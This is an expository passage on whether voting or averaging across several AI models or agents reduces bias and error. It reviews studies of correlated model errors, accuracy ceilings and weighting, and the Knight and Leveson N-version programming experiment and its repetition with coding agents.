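Interpreting an instruction offers no such switch. A designer could tell one agent to think like a finance director and another like a customer-service manager, but the instructions don't guarantee how far each will lean. If their biases are +a and −c, their average bias is (a − c)/2. This is smaller in size than both biases only if the larger is less than three times the smaller. Agents at +6 and −3 average +1.5, which is closer to zero than either, but agents at +6 and −2 average +2, which is no better than the second agent alone. If the second agent actually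 leans the same way as the first, at +2, the average is +4.

A principal who knows the size of each agent's bias can choose weights that cancel the biases exactly, such as 25% and 75% for biases of +6 and −2. But measuring the biases takes reference cases, and with those the principal could subtract each bias directly. Pairing is more useful when the principal knows only the sign of each bias. If one agent's readings are reliably too high on average and another's too low, and they average 16% and 8% respectively, the true value lies between the two.

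The agents' biases must also be opposite on the specific task. Suppose two agents have overall biases of +4 and −4. The phrase "without hurting service" could add +2 to the first and +7 to the second, which would leave them at +6 and +3, both in the same direction. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study of estimation problems, steering pairs of agents towards opposite strategies had no detectable effect.

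### How alike different models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They used published multiple-choice answers from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

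Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But when all the models tend to choose the same wrong option, voting is unlikely to correct the error.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for shared companies and designs. On Helm, coming from the same company was associated with 2.2 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, while a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more. A principal who picks the best model from each of several companies therefore gets less independence than they might expect from using different companies. Gorbett and colleagues found that using different model families lowered the correlation between errors but did little to reduce shared errors.

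Kohli's nine judges came from seven families but were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Their errors also favored one label. Overuse of "contradiction" accounted for 51% of the mistakes on the items all nine got wrong, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of the items overall.

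The panel was not meaningfully more accurate than its best member on any of three sets of sentences. It scored 72.0% against the best member's 71.8% on the first set, 77.7% against 84.2% on the second, and 88.7% against 91.2% on the third. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by their accuracy, measured against the correct answers. This and a standard method for estimating judges' error rates recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost to correlation.

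The Colombian law test had a similar result. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often selected that option.

Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is true for a principal who already knows which model is best. But the 15 models averaged only 74.6% accuracy, and the vote beat 11 of them. Voting was almost ten percentage points more accurate than choosing a model at random would be on average, but six points less accurate than choosing Gemini.

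*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026. When all three models gave a Buy or Sell recommendation on the same stock, all three recommendations were Buy 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% for independent models of the same accuracy.

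The high correlation follows almost directly from the agreement. The models are all judging the same share price, so three identical recommendations are either all right or all wrong. The unanimous Buys were right somewhat more often than the stocks rose overall, by 8.6 percentage points in calm markets and 7.0 after a fall, so the models weren't simply recommending every stock. The study shows that the models tend to lean the same way, but it doesn't show how much of this shared tendency is a mistake, and it covers mostly technology stocks over nine months. DeepSeek recommended Sell 27.5% of the time and Claude only 1.8%, but this difference had almost no effect on the days when all three models gave a recommendation on the same stock. A model that differs from the others overall may therefore still agree with them when they judge the same stock.

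### When every model fails

A vote can only return an answer that at least one model gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, derives a limit on accuracy from this. If all the models in a group are wrong on the same fraction β of the tasks, then voting, or any other method that selects one of their answers, can be right on at most 1 − β of the tasks.

Correlations between pairs of models don't reveal β. Suppose two groups of three models each face four equally common kinds of task:

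| Kind of task | Models that fail in the first group | Models that fail in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A |
| 2 | A and C | B |
| 3 | B and C | C |
| 4 | None | A, B and C |

In both groups, each model fails on half of the tasks and each pair fails together on a quarter, so the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. The first group has the higher ceiling, 100% against 75%, but a majority vote is right on only 25% of the tasks in that group, compared with 75% in the second. A high ceiling means that on most tasks at least one model is right, but the majority may still be wrong.

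Chen measured β for up to 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 mathematics problems that require a written answer, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that all would be wrong on 2.1%. The best single model was right on 83.6% of the problems, so perfect selection among the models' answers could have gained at most 11.2 points.

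Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model failed. When 79 of these questions were asked without the options, every model failed the same 10 (12.7%). The difference is partly because multiple choice lets some models in a large group guess correctly. Most delegated instructions resemble the version without options, because nobody gives the agent a list of readings that includes the right one.

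Chen's limit doesn't apply to averages, because an average can be right even when every answer in it is wrong. If one agent reads the delivery instruction as 16% and another reads it as 4%, both are wrong, but their average is the intended 10%. Averaging can therefore cancel opposite errors in numerical answers, whereas a vote can only select one of the answers given.

### The cost of a weaker member

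A mixed group usually has to include some agents that are less accurate than the best one. Take two agents with no overall bias, and measure their typical errors over many tasks. Let the better agent's typical error be 1, the other's x and the correlation between their errors r. The mean squared error of their average is:

(1 + x² + 2rx)/4

This is less than 1, the better agent's own mean squared error, only if x < √(r² + 3) − r. The more alike their errors are, the less accuracy the principal can afford to give up:

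| Error correlation r | Largest typical error at which the second agent still helps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 times the better agent's |
| 0.4 | 1.38 times |
| 0.8 | 1.11 times |
| 0.96 | 1.02 times |

Giving the weaker agent less weight reduces the damage. If its typical error is twice the stronger agent's and r is 0.3, weighting the two equally raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.55, while giving the weaker agent about 10% of the weight lowers it to 0.96. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) found this pattern in an experiment where language models investigated digital evidence. The two most accurate models differed widely in accuracy, and combining them helped only when the weaker one had between a twelfth and a sixth of the weight.

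In a plain vote, every member has the same weight, so adding weaker agents can lower accuracy. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority is right 87% of the time, which is worse than the first agent alone. If the two weaker agents were each right 80% of the time, still with independent errors, the majority would be right 93% of the time. If the two 70% agents always agree with each other, they win every vote, and accuracy falls to 70%. *RAL2M* (2026) warns of this danger in customer-service systems, where several similar weak models can outvote a strong one.

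Chen tested every possible trio from a pool of 15 models. On average, a trio's vote scored about 10 percentage points below its own best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points below on an easier one. In Arbuzov's model, diversity can likewise fail to reduce bias, because the part that averaging can't remove depends on the variance of the judges' bias multiplied by its correlation between judges. Replacing judges that have a variance of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.9 with judges at 0.49 and 0.5 raises this product from 0.225 to 0.245, so the new panel is slightly worse even though its judges are less alike.

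### Groups that do benefit

Mixing works better when the members are about equally accurate. In another experiment, Chen took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared combinations of their answers with repeated answers from the best model. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and at 0.80 between repeated answers from one model. When each group had three answers, the mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average, and its advantage ranged from 1 to 5 points across 60 ways of dividing the data. On mathematics problems, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2 points, which could have been due to chance.

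This result is better than Fortuna and Bertalanič's on estimation problems, where mixtures of similarly accurate models beat the average team of copies of a single model, but not copies of the best model. Together, the two experiments suggest that mixing similarly accurate models is reasonable when a principal can't tell which one is best, but that the gain is only a few points.

Combining models' answers with fitted weights can be more accurate than averaging them equally. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), 15 models estimated the probabilities of various events, using questions from the prediction market Manifold. Douven fitted the weights on 160 older questions, then tested them on 94 questions that were settled only after the models' training data ended. A simple weighted combination and a small neural network were each more accurate than every individual model, the plain average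 and the median.

The simple combination did about as well as the network, which suggests that the gain came from choosing suitable weights. When Douven searched for short formulas that imitated the network, the simplest useful one depended only on how much the models disagreed. Such a formula can be useful even if the models are all biased in the same direction, because a shared bias doesn't affect their disagreement.

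Testing only on later questions mattered because a model may already have read the outcomes of earlier ones. The large commercial models appeared to be 35.8% better than the small ones on the full set, but only 8.9% better on the later questions. The experiment is good evidence that different models hold useful information that no single model has. It is weaker evidence that their biases cancel on their own, because fitting the weights required 160 known outcomes, and the fitted weights may also correct a bias that all the models share. The models were still much less accurate than the prediction market.

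### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers tested the same idea decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The argument for its reliability depended on the assumption that programs written separately would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. From the same specification, 27 students (9 from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California, Irvine) each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to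 enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared 241 outputs per test with those of a trusted reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Programs from both universities shared the mistakes. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles themselves, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

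Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop N-version programming, and several former students objected to the experiment. They argued that it had used a "casual programming process" and classroom programmers on a small problem, and that proper methods would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had found few identical faults. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a process with explicit requirements for diversity and strict rules to isolate the teams.

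In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that their critics had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a low count of identical faults doesn't establish independence. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by methods close to those the critics recommended, had also produced results inconsistent with independence. Knight and Leveson added that the critics' later specifications prescribed algorithms in such detail that programs had little room to differ.

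Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence, since their critics offered no test of it. Nobody had compared their process with a stricter one on the same problem, so it was still unclear whether a stricter process would have produced fewer shared failures. But Knight and Leveson did not dismiss voting. In their reply, they put the average failure rate of three-program teams at about 40 per million tests, compared with 700 for a single program. The individual rates imply that the teams would have failed only about once per million tests if their programs had failed independently. No more than 8 of the 27 programs ever failed on the same test, so a vote of all 27 would have been right every time.

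In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 48 programs that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same tests, and in 81 of those pairs the two programs were written in different languages. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes a different circle.

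Voting in groups of three lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence for N-version programming, but one very poor program caused 10,469 failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. A group of three still failed when two members shared the mistake about circles. A vote of all 48 would have been right on every test, because 27 of the programs never failed.

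A large vote would have worked in both experiments because most programmers understood the specification, but it can't correct errors caused by a misleading brief. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists shared readings of an ambiguous specification among the causes of the 1986 failures. However, Knight and Leveson said that none of the common faults they examined came from the specification, which an earlier project had already debugged.

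Their paper also describes two attempts to vary the specification itself. One team used two independently written specifications and compared them, which exposed faults before programming began. Another project used three specifications in three different languages, but one person had written all of them, so they were independent only in form. The same would be true of three briefs that one managing agent wrote in different words.
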